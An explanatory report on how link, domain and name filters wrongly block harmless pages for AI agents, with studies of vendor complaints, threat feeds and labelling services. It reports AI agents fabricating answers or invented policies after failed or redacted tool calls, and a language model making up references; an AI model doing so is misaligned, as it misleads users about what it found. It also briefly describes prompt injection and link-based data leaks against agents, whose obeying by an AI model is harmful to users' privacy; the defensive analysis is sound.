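# Collateral Damage from Link, Domain and Name Filters in AI Agents

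## How link, domain and name filters work in front of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, open pages, run code or send messages on a user's behalf. The companies that build agents often put filters between the model and those tools. A link, domain or name filter checks an address or a name against a list, or gives it a score, and blocks it if the result is bad. The filter doesn't need to examine the page itself, so it is fast and cheap to run. But it will block some harmless pages because their addresses resemble a dangerous one, share a host with one, or are too new to have a history. A harmless item that a filter treats as harmful is called a false positive.

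The filters guard against real dangers. Phishing pages imitate a bank or an employer to collect passwords, and malware pages try to install hostile software. Agents also face prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an e-mail from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. The e-mail, written as routine office business about a restructuring, asked the assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

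Opening a link can also leak data by itself, because web servers commonly log the URLs that visitors request. If an attacker gets an agent to open `attacker.example/collect?data=` with the user's e-mail address added to the end, the attacker can read that address in the server's log, whatever the page shows. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this attack. Kong, Wu and colleagues found in *MalURLBench* (2026) that models are poor at spotting malicious links unaided, which is one reason to have a separate program check them.

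### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an agent how to take apart an old bicycle hub gear. The agent sends a query to a search tool and gets a list of titles and links. The model picks a promising result, a page on a blog by someone called Anna, and passes the link to a fetch tool. The fetch tool downloads the page and returns it as text to the model, which then writes an answer or repeats the process. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool that Claude models use to open pages, describes the same sequence of search, choice, fetch and answer.

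A filter can sit at several points on this path, and its position determines how much information the model receives about a block. A filter on the search results removes Anna's page before the list reaches the model. The model then receives nine results instead of ten, with no indication that one was removed.

When a filter placed just before the fetch blocks a link, the agent gets an error instead of a page. Anthropic lists separate error codes for a link that domain rules or model restrictions forbid, a page that the web server failed to deliver, and a fault inside the tool. If the filter itself can't give an answer, for instance because it can't reach its list, it must either block the link (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

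Refusals at this point are not rare. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial search services to read 299 files that popular sites publish for machines, such as sitemaps and news feeds. They excluded every site whose robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, disallowed any of the four. Anthropic's service still refused 19% of the plain-text files and 14 to 19% of the XML files, and its answers gave the site's domain as the reason. Why those domains were off limits is unknown, so the figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

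A filter can also check a page's content after the download. This filter is often a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the agent gets it. It may withhold the whole page or cut out a passage. OpenAI doubts that this works well against prompt injection, because recognising a well-made attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context. The last place a filter can act is the final output, where it can block the answer or blank out a name in it after the agent has done all the work.

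Websites also refuse requests from agents. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple automated client and got an explicit refusal for 21.5% of them. Publishers and their hosting companies issue these refusals for their own reasons, but the agent receives them through the same tool as a safety block.

### What a filter can match in an address

Suppose Anna's page is at `https://anna.blogs.example.com/repairs/hub.html?page=2`. The host is the part between the double slash and the next slash, `anna.blogs.example.com`. Its last part, `com`, is a public suffix, an ending under which people can register names. The registrable domain, `example.com`, is the public suffix plus the label in front of it, and is the part that someone registers. The labels further left are subdomains, which the owner of `example.com` can create at will. The path, `/repairs/hub.html`,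 follows the host and gives the page's place on the server. The parameters, here `page=2`, follow the question mark and are extra values that the server may use to build the page.

A filter can match at any of these levels, and the choice decides how much goes down with the target:

| Entry on the list | What the filter refuses |
|---|---|
| `example.com` | Every site and page under the registrable domain |
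| `blogs.example.com` | Every blog on the platform |
| `anna.blogs.example.com` | Anna's whole blog |
| `anna.blogs.example.com/repairs/` | All her pages in that folder |
| `anna.blogs.example.com/repairs/hub.html` | One page, with any parameters |
| The full address with `?page=2` | One page with exactly that parameter |

Google's *URLs and Hashing*, part of the documentation for the Safe Browsing blocklist, specifies the procedure. The checking program first converts the host to lower case, decodes escaped characters and drops anything after a `#`, so that different spellings of an address come out the same. It then forms up to five versions of the host, from the registrable domain leftwards to the full host, and up to six versions of the path, from the bare `/` to the full path with parameters. This gives at most 30 combinations to look up. Anna's address has three host versions and four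 path versions, so the program tries twelve, and one match is enough. An entry for a host and folder therefore covers every subdomain of that host and every page below that folder, as the search pattern in Google Cloud's *Hashing URLs* shows. The procedure also drops the port number, so two unrelated services that share a host and differ only in port will match the same entries.

The registrable domain often marks the boundary between one owner and the next, but hosting platforms complicate this. WHATWG's *URL Standard*, the specification for how software should read web addresses, uses a shared file called the Public Suffix List to determine registrable domains. That file contains `github.io`, under which many people publish sites, so `whatwg.github.io` counts as a registrable domain of its own. A checker following Google's procedure would never look up bare `github.io` for a page there.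 If the list lacks a platform, however, the platform itself becomes the registrable domain and all its customers look like parts of one site. WHATWG warns against treating public suffixes or registrable domains as a hard security boundary, since copies of the list differ from program to program. Two filters can therefore disagree about whether Anna's blog is a separate site or part of its hosting platform.

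### Lists, scores and names

A blocklist names the addresses, domains or names that a filter refuses, and lets everything else pass. Its errors come from entries that are wrong, outdated or too broad. An allowlist lets only the items it names pass without further checks, which gives firmer protection but makes almost the whole web a potential false positive. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) calls Anthropic's allowlist setting a much stronger defence against data leaks than its ban on links that the model makes up, provided that none of the listed domains can pass data to an attacker. An allowlist can still fail, because a link can start on a trusted domain and redirect elsewhere, as OpenAI points out. Anthropic also warns of domains that replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same.

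A reputation classifier covers addresses that nobody has listed yet. It scores an item as safe or unsafe based on its history, age, popularity, ownership or resemblance to known threats. The operator chooses a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages. On shared services, a score for the whole domain can make a harmful page look safe or a harmless page look unsafe. Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026) note in *TraceScope* that criminals put password-stealing forms on Google Forms because the domain's good reputation carries them past filters. Filters can also block a harmless small blog because its host has a bad reputation.

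Name filters are the crudest type. They search the user's question, a page or the answer for a string of letters, such as the name of a person or company. An address belongs to one owner at a time, but thousands of people can share a name, and the letters alone don't show which one is meant. A name collision occurs when a filter treats two different sites, people or things as one because their names or addresses match. A rule aimed at one person then applies to everyone who shares the name, and to pages that merely mention it.

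### How many of the blocks are right

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter treats as harmful. Precision is the share of blocked items that really are harmful. A filter with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision if the base rate, the share of all items met in practice that are harmful, is low.

Take an illustrative filter, with numbers that describe no actual product. One link in a thousand is harmful (a base rate of 0.1%), the filter catches 95% of the harmful links, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Out of 100,000 links, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. Of the 99,900 harmless links it blocks 0.5%, or about 500. That makes some 595 blocks, of which 95 are correct, so the precision is about 16%. Five blocks in six hit something harmless. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

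precision = *r·b* / (*r·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

Harmless links are so numerous that even a small error rate produces many more wrong blocks than correct ones. At a base rate of 1%, the same filter's precision rises to about 66%. To reach 50% precision at the original base rate, the filter could wrongly block only about 0.095% of harmless links, or roughly one in 1,050.

A precision figure is of little use without the base rate, the share of links that are harmful, because test sets usually contain far more attacks than ordinary browsing does. TraceScope, built by Zhang and colleagues, sends one agent to explore a suspicious page in an isolated browser and has a second agent judge the recorded evidence. On 708 addresses, 241 of them phishing, it reached a precision of 0.94 and caught 78% of the phishing pages. These figures imply about 12 false alarms among the 467 harmless pages, a false-positive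 rate near 2.6%. At the same rates, precision would drop to about 3% in traffic where one link in a thousand is harmful. TraceScope is meant for links that a user or a simpler filter has already flagged, where the base rate is high.

The 16% figure also doesn't determine whether the illustrative filter is worth having. Stopping 95 attacks may well justify losing 500 pages if each lost page does little harm.

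### Wrong blocks over a long task

A false-positive rate of 0.5% matters more for an agent than for someone who clicks one link, because agents open "dozens of links in a single task", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI*. If each harmless link has a 0.995 chance of getting through, an agent that opens 60 of them has a 1 − 0.995^60 chance of meeting at least one wrong block, or about 26%. For a long research task with 300 links, the chance is about 78%, and the expected number of wrong blocks is 1.5.

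The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster, because one list entry can cover a whole registrable domain and questions on one subject repeatedly lead to the same few hosts. Zhang studied web pages cited as sources for claims that experts had checked, and found that 8.2% of the apparently successful downloads were block pages or bot tests. Four hosts, all document-sharing or scholarly sites, accounted for 67% of these. In the test set, 35 of the 36 pages from the scholarly publisher MDPI's site were unusable. These were mostly failures on the websites' side and involved no safety filter, but the errors of a filter that works by host can cluster for the same reason.

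Bunching concentrates the damage in fewer tasks without changing the average. In the extreme case, all 60 links of a task lie on one host, and the filter is wrong about one host in 200. Then 99.5% of such tasks run without trouble and 0.5% lose every page, which still averages 0.3 wrong blocks per task. If the errors were independent, an affected agent would lose one page out of 60 and could probably find the same fact on another. With bunching, it loses all its sources at once, and trying another page on the same site will not help.

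### A blocked person and a blocked agent

When a browser blocks a page, the user sees a warning with the address, usually a reason, and often a button to continue anyway. If Anna's sister saw such a warning on Anna's blog, she would know at once that it was wrong. But the user of an agent typically sees only the finished answer. To produce it, the agent may have replaced the blocked page with a worse source, tried the same link several times, guessed, or concluded that the information doesn't exist.

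That list is inferred from how agents work. There seem to be no direct measurements of what agents do after a safety filter wrongly blocks a page. The closest studies, on failing tools and unreadable websites, suggest that what the agent does next depends heavily on whether it receives an explicit refusal.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made a model look up a value with a tool that returned nothing usable, then graded what it told the user. They counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value the tool had not supplied or invented a policy as the excuse for having none. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest replies under their main prompt. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a redaction mark, 45.3% of replies were dishonest. When it reported success but returned an empty result, 8.1% were.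 Filters can produce similar tool output, since blanking names in a page leaves redactions and pruning search results can leave an empty list. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old.

Explicit refusals helped less when Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four other models in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They planted faults in multi-step tasks involving files, databases and a small web server. After a "permission denied" error, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure, but 15.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. A further experiment varied only what the faulty tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and a plain denial in 16.0%. A clear error message therefore lowers the risk of a guess but does not remove it. Agents also don't always get a clear error message. By Zhang's automatic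 labels, 20.9% of the pages returned with a success code lacked their main content, and some of these were block pages.

An agent that cannot read one page on the open web can nearly always find another, and some products direct it to do so. For example, OpenAI's link check may tell the agent to try a different website. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) examines how this substitution affects answers. It covers 37,927 agent tasks, each a buyer's question about one of 1,056 businesses, and compares businesses whose sites agents could read easily with equally well-known businesses whose sites they could not. Agents built the answer from the business's own pages 78% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. For the same business, question and agent, answers built only from the business's site were 41% more accurate on average than other answers, which were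 3.7 times as likely to contain none of the facts the buyer had asked for. Agents left facts out more often than they invented them. These results call for caution because the researchers' own company produces the readability score used to sort the sites, and because the unreadable group mixes sites that block agents with sites that merely need JavaScript. Omissions are hard for users to notice, and the benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts it as a fault when an agent works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete.

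Fetchers differ in how they retry. When a test server refused access, Chen and colleagues saw one request each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers and several overlapping ones from xAI's. A person can reload a failed page a minute later, but these services store failures. After the researchers repaired a page, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they watched, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's fetcher sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and even after it downloaded the repaired page, 70% of its answers still quoted the old error. These were server errors, not filter verdicts. If an agent's tools store a wrong block in the same way, the page will stay hidden for some time after somebody corrects the list.

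## Wrongly blocked domains reported to Palo Alto Networks, 2019 to 2024

Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose firewalls stop office computers from reaching domains it considers malicious, keeps a record of its customers' complaints. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of this record in *Indicator of Benignity*. Three of the five authors work for the company and two for the University of California, Irvine. Liu and colleagues call the company only "SV" in the paper but name it in their conference slides.

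An outsider could hardly have obtained this data, but the researchers who ruled on complaints about the detectors had also built them. The published part of the data contains only domains that outside feeds had flagged, so nobody else can recheck most of the rulings.

The service covers more than 65,000 organisations and handles about 7 billion DNS queries a day. (DNS translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers.) Its detectors flag about 1.6 million new domains a day as malicious. A customer who thinks a block is wrong can fill in a web form with the domain, its current category, a suggested category and an optional comment. A researcher then investigates and decides whether to lift the block. From 2019 to 2024 the company received 123,491 such complaints and accepted 121,073 of them, or 98%.

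### What a count of complaints measures

The 98% figure is the share of complaints that succeeded. It is not a false-positive rate or a precision figure, because it leaves out harmless domains that the detectors passed and blocked domains that drew no complaint. Most complaints come from corporate security analysts, who have probably checked the site before writing in, so 98% of complaints could succeed whether the detectors were excellent or terrible.

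Even as a success rate, the figure is slightly uncertain. A table in the paper that groups complaints by the customers' comments adds up to 118,783 accepted and 4,708 rejected, a rate of 96%, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The company also kept no record of why its researchers accepted a complaint, so Liu and colleagues had to search for the evidence again. For about 41% of the accepted complaints, they found neither a web page in the domain's favour nor a convincing comment from the customer. Some of that evidence may have disappeared over the years, but the company may also have accepted some complaints only because nobody could still show that the domain was harmful.

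Some accepted complaints also concern detections that were correct when the company made them. If criminals hack a website and the owner later removes their code, a customer is right to complain that the site is still blocked.

Apart from that, the number of complaints is a minimum for the number of wrong blocks, because customers may never notice an error, or may add the domain to their own allowlist without telling the vendor. Liu and colleagues argue that most unreported errors do little harm. That is plausible for domains that nobody visits, but errors can go unreported for other reasons. *Filtering policy* (Richards, 2024) describes wrong blocks at Nominet, the British domain registry, which also runs a filtering DNS service. Some of the domains were very popular, yet blocking them seemed to cause customers little or no trouble. Richards suggests that machines were looking them up, rather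 than people using browsers.

### Complaints against detections

The accepted complaints averaged 55 a day over the 2,192 days of the study. With 1.6 million detections a day, that is about one complaint for every 29,000 detections.

Some vendors advertise ratios of this kind as false-positive rates. Infoblox, a DNS security company, gives a "reported false positive" rate of 0.00015% for 2022 in *False positives are overrated*. The rate is customer complaints divided by 32 million listed items, which works out to about 50 to 60 complaints that year. Infoblox now advertises 0.0002%. Control D, which sells a competing DNS filter, declines to quote a single rate, partly because a count of complaints doesn't measure every blocked query.

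The ratio makes the harm look smaller than it is, partly because the detections include huge numbers of names that nobody would ever visit. One of Palo Alto Networks' detectors flags about 11 million names a day that malware generates by formula, and almost none of them is registered. That is more than the headline total of 1.6 million, so the two figures evidently count different things. In March and April 2025 the company flagged about 15.1 million host names that belonged to a registered domain, or some 244,000 a day. The 55 complaints a day equal about one for every 4,400 of those host names.

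A single complaint can also represent many blocked visits. Although 97.7% of the host names in the complaints drew only one, other people may have run into the same block. Once the company accepts a complaint, it lifts the block, and nobody else has a reason to write. The ratio also gives a forgotten spam domain the same weight as a firm's telephone provider. Customers reported losing e-mail and internet calls, and Liu and colleagues write that wrong blocks occasionally cost customers money.

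### Where the errors came from

For each error, the study has the type of any in-house detector involved and any customer comment, but no direct record of the cause. About a fifth of the wrongly blocked host names came from outside feeds alone, and the table covers the rest. Its last column relies on the rough assumption that the daily average held for all six years. A domain can count in several rows.

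| What the detector looks for | Accepted complaints | Detections per day | Detections per accepted complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web pages | 86,401 | 260,000 | 6,600 |
| General signs of abuse | 8,154 | 5,000 | 1,300 |
| Names that malware generates by formula | 1,114 | 11 million | 22 million |
| Imitations of known names | 810 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Data hidden in DNS queries | 394 | 13 | 72 |
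| Names that lead a browser into the user's own network | 64 | 20 | 690 |
| Names that hop quickly between servers | 39 | 43 | 2,400 |
| Subdomains that attackers add to someone else's domain | 0 | 203 | none accepted |

Most complaints concern the detectors of malicious pages, and most of the domains in those complaints belong to small businesses with weak security. Liu and colleagues write that in many cases criminals broke into the site, the detector correctly flagged it, and the block stayed after the owner cleaned it up, but they give no count. Only about 2,400 comments mention a clean-up, though 38% of complaints have no comment.

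In more than 19,000 complaints, customers wrote that they needed the blocked domain, often for work. Most of these domains were blocked because of a hacked website, but blocking a domain also stops services unrelated to the hacked page, such as e-mail. Liu and colleagues conclude that security services should block only the malicious traffic.

General-purpose detectors drew far more complaints per detection than most specialised ones, though the specialised detector of data hidden in DNS queries drew even more. Infoblox gives an example of how general-purpose detectors go wrong. A company called DCipher Analytics registered a domain in response to the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, and Infoblox and several other vendors flagged it as malicious. The registration was private, the name contained words that phishers use after disasters, and its top-level domain, registrar and host were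 all popular with criminals. Each of these features is reasonable evidence of phishing, but a legitimate new domain can have all of them.

In 8,034 complaints, the customer claimed to own the domain. The detector for imitation domains drew only 830 complaints in total, so it can't explain most of these, although Liu and colleagues say it does. They reason that a company's second domain can look like a fake of its first.

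Subdomains of `weebly.com`, a shared hosting service where anyone can build a website, drew the most complaints, 2,125. `blogspot.com` was second with 146. But few domains drew repeated complaints. The 123,491 complaints involve 113,738 registrable domains, so a short list of exceptions would correct very few of the errors.

The 2,772 host names with more than one complaint mostly belong to tools for testing a network's defences, which attackers also use. One of them drew 54 complaints. The company usually keeps blocking these host names, and whether that is an error depends on who is using the tool.

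### Months before a complaint

About 10% of the complaints came within a week of the detection, 23% within 30 days and half within 120 days. Some came years later. One customer pointed out that the entry for a domain dated from 2015.

This is the time until a complaint, and the domain may have been wrongly blocked for a longer or shorter time. The company's review of the complaint lengthens the wrong block, but a hacked site may have become harmless only a week before the customer wrote. Perhaps nobody tried to visit the domain until then. These figures don't include errors that nobody reported.

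Liu and colleagues recommend running a detector for more than four months before judging its errors. If this pattern holds, an operator who tries a new feed for 30 days could expect to see less than a quarter of the complaints its detections will eventually cause.

### Why popularity lists miss most of the errors

Vendors usually try to prevent wrong blocks by exempting popular domains. Palo Alto Networks already does this, so the complaints are about wrong blocks that its exemptions did not prevent. It exempts domains that have stayed in the top million of Tranco, a public popularity ranking, for the past 30 days. It also exempts the million domains its customers look up most, known hosting services, and a small set of domains that staff picked. Some detectors can override these exemptions, for example when someone has hacked a popular site.

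Liu and colleagues tested whether longer lists would help by combining four public rankings, Alexa, Majestic, Cisco Umbrella and Quantcast. They left out Tranco because it already merges such lists. They counted a registrable domain as covered if it had appeared in any of the four since January 2019. Even by this generous rule, the four lists covered only about 38% of the registrable domains in the complaints.

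An allowlist of popular sites would miss many of the wrongly blocked domains, mainly because they are obscure. About half rank below five million in Google's ranking of sites by Chrome traffic. A list long enough to include them would also exempt many malicious domains, since the existing top-million lists already contain some. Exempting a platform such as `weebly.com` would also let its phishing pages through, so a careful operator could not get the full 38% from an allowlist.

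### Searching for signs that a domain is harmless

Security companies collect "indicators of compromise", which are traces that link a domain to an attack. Liu and colleagues propose collecting the opposite, "indicators of benignity", which are pieces of web content that attribute a domain to a legitimate app or organisation. Anyone can put up a page praising their own domain, so the researchers' program, IOBHunter, accepts a page as an indicator only if it can trace the page's credibility back to a government website.

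The procedure is easiest to follow on one of the company's real errors, `hillcrestfoods.com`:

1. The program searches the web for the domain and has a language model read the results. Two business directories, Datanyze and ZoomInfo, attribute the domain to a real company.
2. The model checks that the directories' pages are not ones where any member of the public can post. This rules out social media and forums.
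3. Neither directory is a government site, so the program searches for the directories themselves. It finds Datanyze on the website of California's attorney general and ZoomInfo on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.
4. The program passes this trust down the chain and treats the food company's domain as legitimate. By default it gives up after three rounds of searching.

One weakness in the chain is that a mention on a regulator's site is evidence that ZoomInfo exists as a business, but hardly evidence that every entry in its directory is accurate. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can buy an expired domain and profit from its previous owner's good reputation. A hacked site keeps its good references too. The researchers therefore add a rule that a domain with both trusted references and solid evidence of malicious activity counts as compromised and should stay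 blocked.

They first tested the program on 66,639 accepted and 669 rejected complaints for which a search had already found something favourable. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, the program found trusted references for 45,591 of the accepted complaints, or 68%. Of all the complaints for which it found such references, the company had accepted 99.2%, a measure known as precision. Accepted complaints made up 99.0% of the test set, so a program that approved every domain would have had almost the same precision.

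The program classified the domain as safe in 359 of the 669 rejected complaints, more than half. Of these domains, 336 were legitimate sites that hackers were still using, and most of the others were security-testing tools. The method would therefore be dangerous without the extra rule for compromised sites.

The 68% figure needs a similar correction, because the test left out accepted complaints for which the first search had found nothing. Of all 121,073 accepted complaints, the program would have removed about 38%. Many of the domains it missed had favourable mentions on social media, which it ignores because attackers could fake them.

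The second test ran on live detections from 1 March to 1 May 2025. The program only logged its findings, and people reviewed them before changing any verdict. Removing domains that matched known attack campaigns left about 1.07 million to check. For 98.5% of these, the search found nothing usable, which is common for malicious domains but also for harmless ones without a website. Of the remaining 16,033, 6,571 had references that the program accepted as reliable. The reviewers confirmed 4,338 of these as wrong blocks and classed 2,051 as hacked legitimate sites. The other 182 had incorrect references, mainly because the language model had made them up.

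If the program had unblocked every domain with a trusted reference, it would have let through the 2,051 hacked sites. With a perfect rule for compromised sites, the program would have unblocked 4,520 domains, 182 of them (4%) on bad evidence. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those 182 were malicious.

The trial also gives the best indication of how many wrong blocks go unreported. The program found about 70 a day, more than the 55 a day that customers had successfully reported in earlier years, even though it examined only domains that had search results and a chain of references leading to a government site. At least 27% of the flagged domains with usable search results were wrong blocks. Among the domains without trusted references, 100 were in Tranco's top million. The researchers established that 14 of these were malicious but couldn't decide about the other 86.

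In their slides, Liu and colleagues call the program over 700 times more effective than Tranco's top million, which contained only 6 of the 4,338 errors. The comparison is unfair because the company had applied its Tranco-based allowlist before the program ran, which left almost no errors for Tranco to catch.

Cost and speed also limit the method. The cheapest language model tested costs $74 per million domains, but the searches cost $35 per thousand requests and take 35 seconds each on average. That is too slow to run before every page an agent opens. An agent on a long task could perhaps wait that long to recheck the few links that a filter blocks, though nobody has tested this.

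### What an agent operator inherits from such a feed

The study covers office networks and did not test any agents. It also counts domains, so it does not estimate how many page visits are wrongly blocked, the figure an agent operator would want most.

Agents may well meet more of these errors than office workers do. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 89% of the sites in ordinary search results were in Tranco's top million, compared with 81 to 86% for five AI search tools. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's Gemini and AI Overviews also retrieve popular sites less often than ordinary Google Search, but are not significantly more likely to use sites with security threats. If agents choose pages the same way, they will open more of the obscure, harmless domains that popularity lists don't protect.

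Palo Alto Networks sells a link check for AI applications as part of Prisma AIRS. The figures from the firewall study don't necessarily apply to it. According to Palo Alto Networks' set-up guide, *Defend*, the check looks for malicious links in a model's prompts and responses, and the operator can make exceptions for whole categories of site. The operator also chooses whether the system allows or blocks the content when a scan takes too long.

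The sample output in Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases* consists of the action "block", the category "malicious" and a true-or-false flag for links. The application must request a separate report to get the address and its specific category. If a response contains ten links, the flag doesn't show which one is bad. An agent with only this result can't tell a bakery's hacked website from a phishing site, and can give little information to a user who might recognise the mistake.

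Palo Alto Networks' *Request to Change the Category of a URL* describes how operators can appeal a site's category. An automated crawler checks the proposed category first, and human editors take over if its result differs. The company does not accept requests about a site's risk level, or about sites it has categorised as newly registered or as having too little content. A harmless new site may therefore have to wait until its label changes on its own.

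Operators can also track where errors come from. Richards and his colleagues at Nominet trace every wrong block to the feed that supplied it and drop feeds that do badly. This requires a feed that records its sources. Agreement between feeds is weaker confirmation than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that many errors in the outside feeds also appeared among Palo Alto Networks' own detections, and they suspect that vendors' verdicts spread from one list to another.

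The appeal process and the tracing both start when somebody notices an error. An agent operator who buys the feed benefits from corrections that office workers requested for sites they use. If only agents visit a site, the feed can keep blocking it for years, because an agent that moves on to the next search result doesn't file a complaint.

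## Threat lists compared on one network's traffic

An operator who can't audit a vendor's feed can still compare what several lists would have blocked in its own traffic. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) did this in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* to learn how protective DNS would perform on a Wisconsin research and education network that serves hundreds of institutions. A protective DNS service returns no server address, or a wrong one, for any domain on its blocklist.

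The researchers chose three free lists that are supposed to contain only threats, not advertising, gambling or adult content. LevelBlue, a security company, publishes a list of phishing and scam domains through its Open Threat Exchange (OTX). A curator known as HaGeZi maintains the Threat Intelligence Feed (TIF), and Fabrice Prigent maintains a malware list at the Université Toulouse Capitole. From 19 to 25 June 2025, the researchers captured more than 890 million packets of DNS answers. These contained 1.79 million unique names, which they matched against the lists.

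| List | Matching names |
|---|---|
| OTX | 27 |
| TIF | 2,907 |
| Toulouse malware list | 236 |
| Both OTX and TIF | 3 |
| Both TIF and Toulouse | 27 |
| Both OTX and Toulouse | 0 |

Of the names that users looked up, 3,140 (0.18%) matched at least one list. Only 30 matched two lists, and none matched all three. The TIF matched twelve times as many names as the Toulouse list, but it included only about a ninth of the names matched by each of the other two lists.

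The TIF and the Toulouse list share 55,451 domains, and 665 domains are on all three lists, but people on this network looked up hardly any of these shared domains. The copies of the lists dated from 13 and 15 June, so the counts leave out anything the curators added during the week of the traffic.

Plonka and colleagues did not check which of the 3,140 matches were wrong. A name on only one list may be a mistake, or it may be a real threat that the other curators haven't found. The researchers withheld the names for privacy and security reasons, so nobody else can check them. They counted names rather than lookups, though they mention one domain that users looked up frequently. One curator kept blocking it, while another made sure that his list did not.

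### Why the lists disagree

Both curators may have been right by their own standards, because they define "threat" differently. If an advertising server delivers mostly harmless adverts and a few malicious ones, one curator will list the whole server to block the malicious adverts, and another will leave it off to keep the harmless ones. Some feeds don't define what they cover and label their entries only "malicious" or "suspicious".

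Curators also look in different places. Some run honeypots, decoy computers that attract attacks, while others collect reports from users. The system in *TIBlender* (2026) gathers warnings from social media in several languages. Six public feeds, which rely on researchers' reports, dedicated crawlers and manual curation, each lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of what the system found.

Even if two curators notice the same attack on the same day, their lists may soon differ because entries expire at different times. In an older comparison, one feed kept each entry for 90 days and another for 30.

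An operator could settle some of these disagreements by checking each item's provenance, the record of who listed it, when, and on what evidence. Plonka and colleagues found provenance largely missing from both free lists and commercial products, and they point out that ICANN's 2025 report on DNS blocking doesn't cover it. Without provenance, an operator whose lists conflict can only choose which curator to trust.

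### Accuracy and coverage

The older comparison, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), studied 47 feeds of IP addresses, the numerical addresses of computers on the internet, mostly with data from December 2017 to July 2018. It defined two measures that an operator could apply to any list. Accuracy is the share of a list's entries that belong on it, and coverage is the share of everything that belongs on the list that the list includes.

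Accuracy resembles a filter's precision, but it counts an entry that gets no visits as much as one that gets many. The complaint ratios that vendors advertise do the same.

Nobody knows the true status of every address, so Li and colleagues calculated a ceiling. They collected addresses that certainly don't belong on a threat list and counted how many were there anyway:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (entries that certainly don't belong ÷ all entries)

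Their collection consisted of addresses that were unreachable when they appeared on a feed, the addresses of about 12,000 websites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study, and the addresses of five content delivery networks. These networks are companies whose servers deliver pages for very many websites.

Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and in 13 of them such addresses made up more than 1% of the entries. The share reached 78.7% in one spam feed, probably on purpose, since some spam lists include address ranges that criminals own but aren't using. Addresses of popular sites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, appeared in 21 feeds. Larger feeds were not reliably more accurate.

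One commercial malware feed contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks and 291 of popular sites. It had about 217,000 entries, so its accuracy could still have been as high as 98%. But a firewall that blocked those few thousand addresses could have cut off many harmless websites.

To measure coverage, the researchers needed a fairly complete record of one kind of attack. They chose scanning, in which a computer tries huge numbers of addresses in search of weaknesses. A "telescope" at the University of California, San Diego, monitors about 16 million mostly unused addresses, so almost anyone who scans the internet at random will hit it. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine feeds that list scanners together contained 1.7% of these. They contained only around 10% even of the scanners that had tried more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in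 a day.

One of these nine feeds, DShield, also contained 68 addresses of popular websites. A list can therefore miss nearly everything it is meant to catch and still block sites it shouldn't.

The data is old, and agent filters match domains and links more often than IP addresses. But low overlap between feeds was a stable pattern at the time; Li and colleagues also found it in data from 2016.

### Site categories, and lists put to other uses

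Many filters block sites by category, such as gambling or malware, and depend on a commercial service to categorize each site. In *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (2020), Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues examined 13 such services and collected labels for up to 4.4 million hostnames. McAfee and Fortinet's FortiGuard labelled about 94% of them. OpenDNS, which relied on volunteers, labelled 15%, and Alexa labelled 0.5%.

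Services differed widely even on sites whose nature was obvious. On 3,519 pornography and gambling sites from hand-checked lists and government registers, FortiGuard gave a fitting label to 98.8%, Bitdefender to 65.8% and Trend Micro to 11.8%. The Trend Micro figure came through VirusTotal, which passes on the verdicts of many security vendors. For the 10,000 most popular domains, Trend Micro's own website had a label for 98%, VirusTotal's version had one for 27%, and the two often gave different labels. An operator who gets a vendor's verdicts through an intermediary may be using an older product.

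Labelling services also apply a platform's label to its users' sites. At OpenDNS, McAfee and FortiGuard, at least 97% of subdomains had the same label as their parent domain, regardless of what was on the page. Another service, Dr.Web, labelled 65% of the domains it classified as both "adult content" and "social network", and 60% of those domains were blogs on `blogspot.com`. An adult-content filter that used these labels could have blocked a blog about bicycle repairs.

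Some of the disagreement is over sites that have no single right category. When pairs of the researchers labelled 200 sites by hand, they chose different categories for 35.5% of them.

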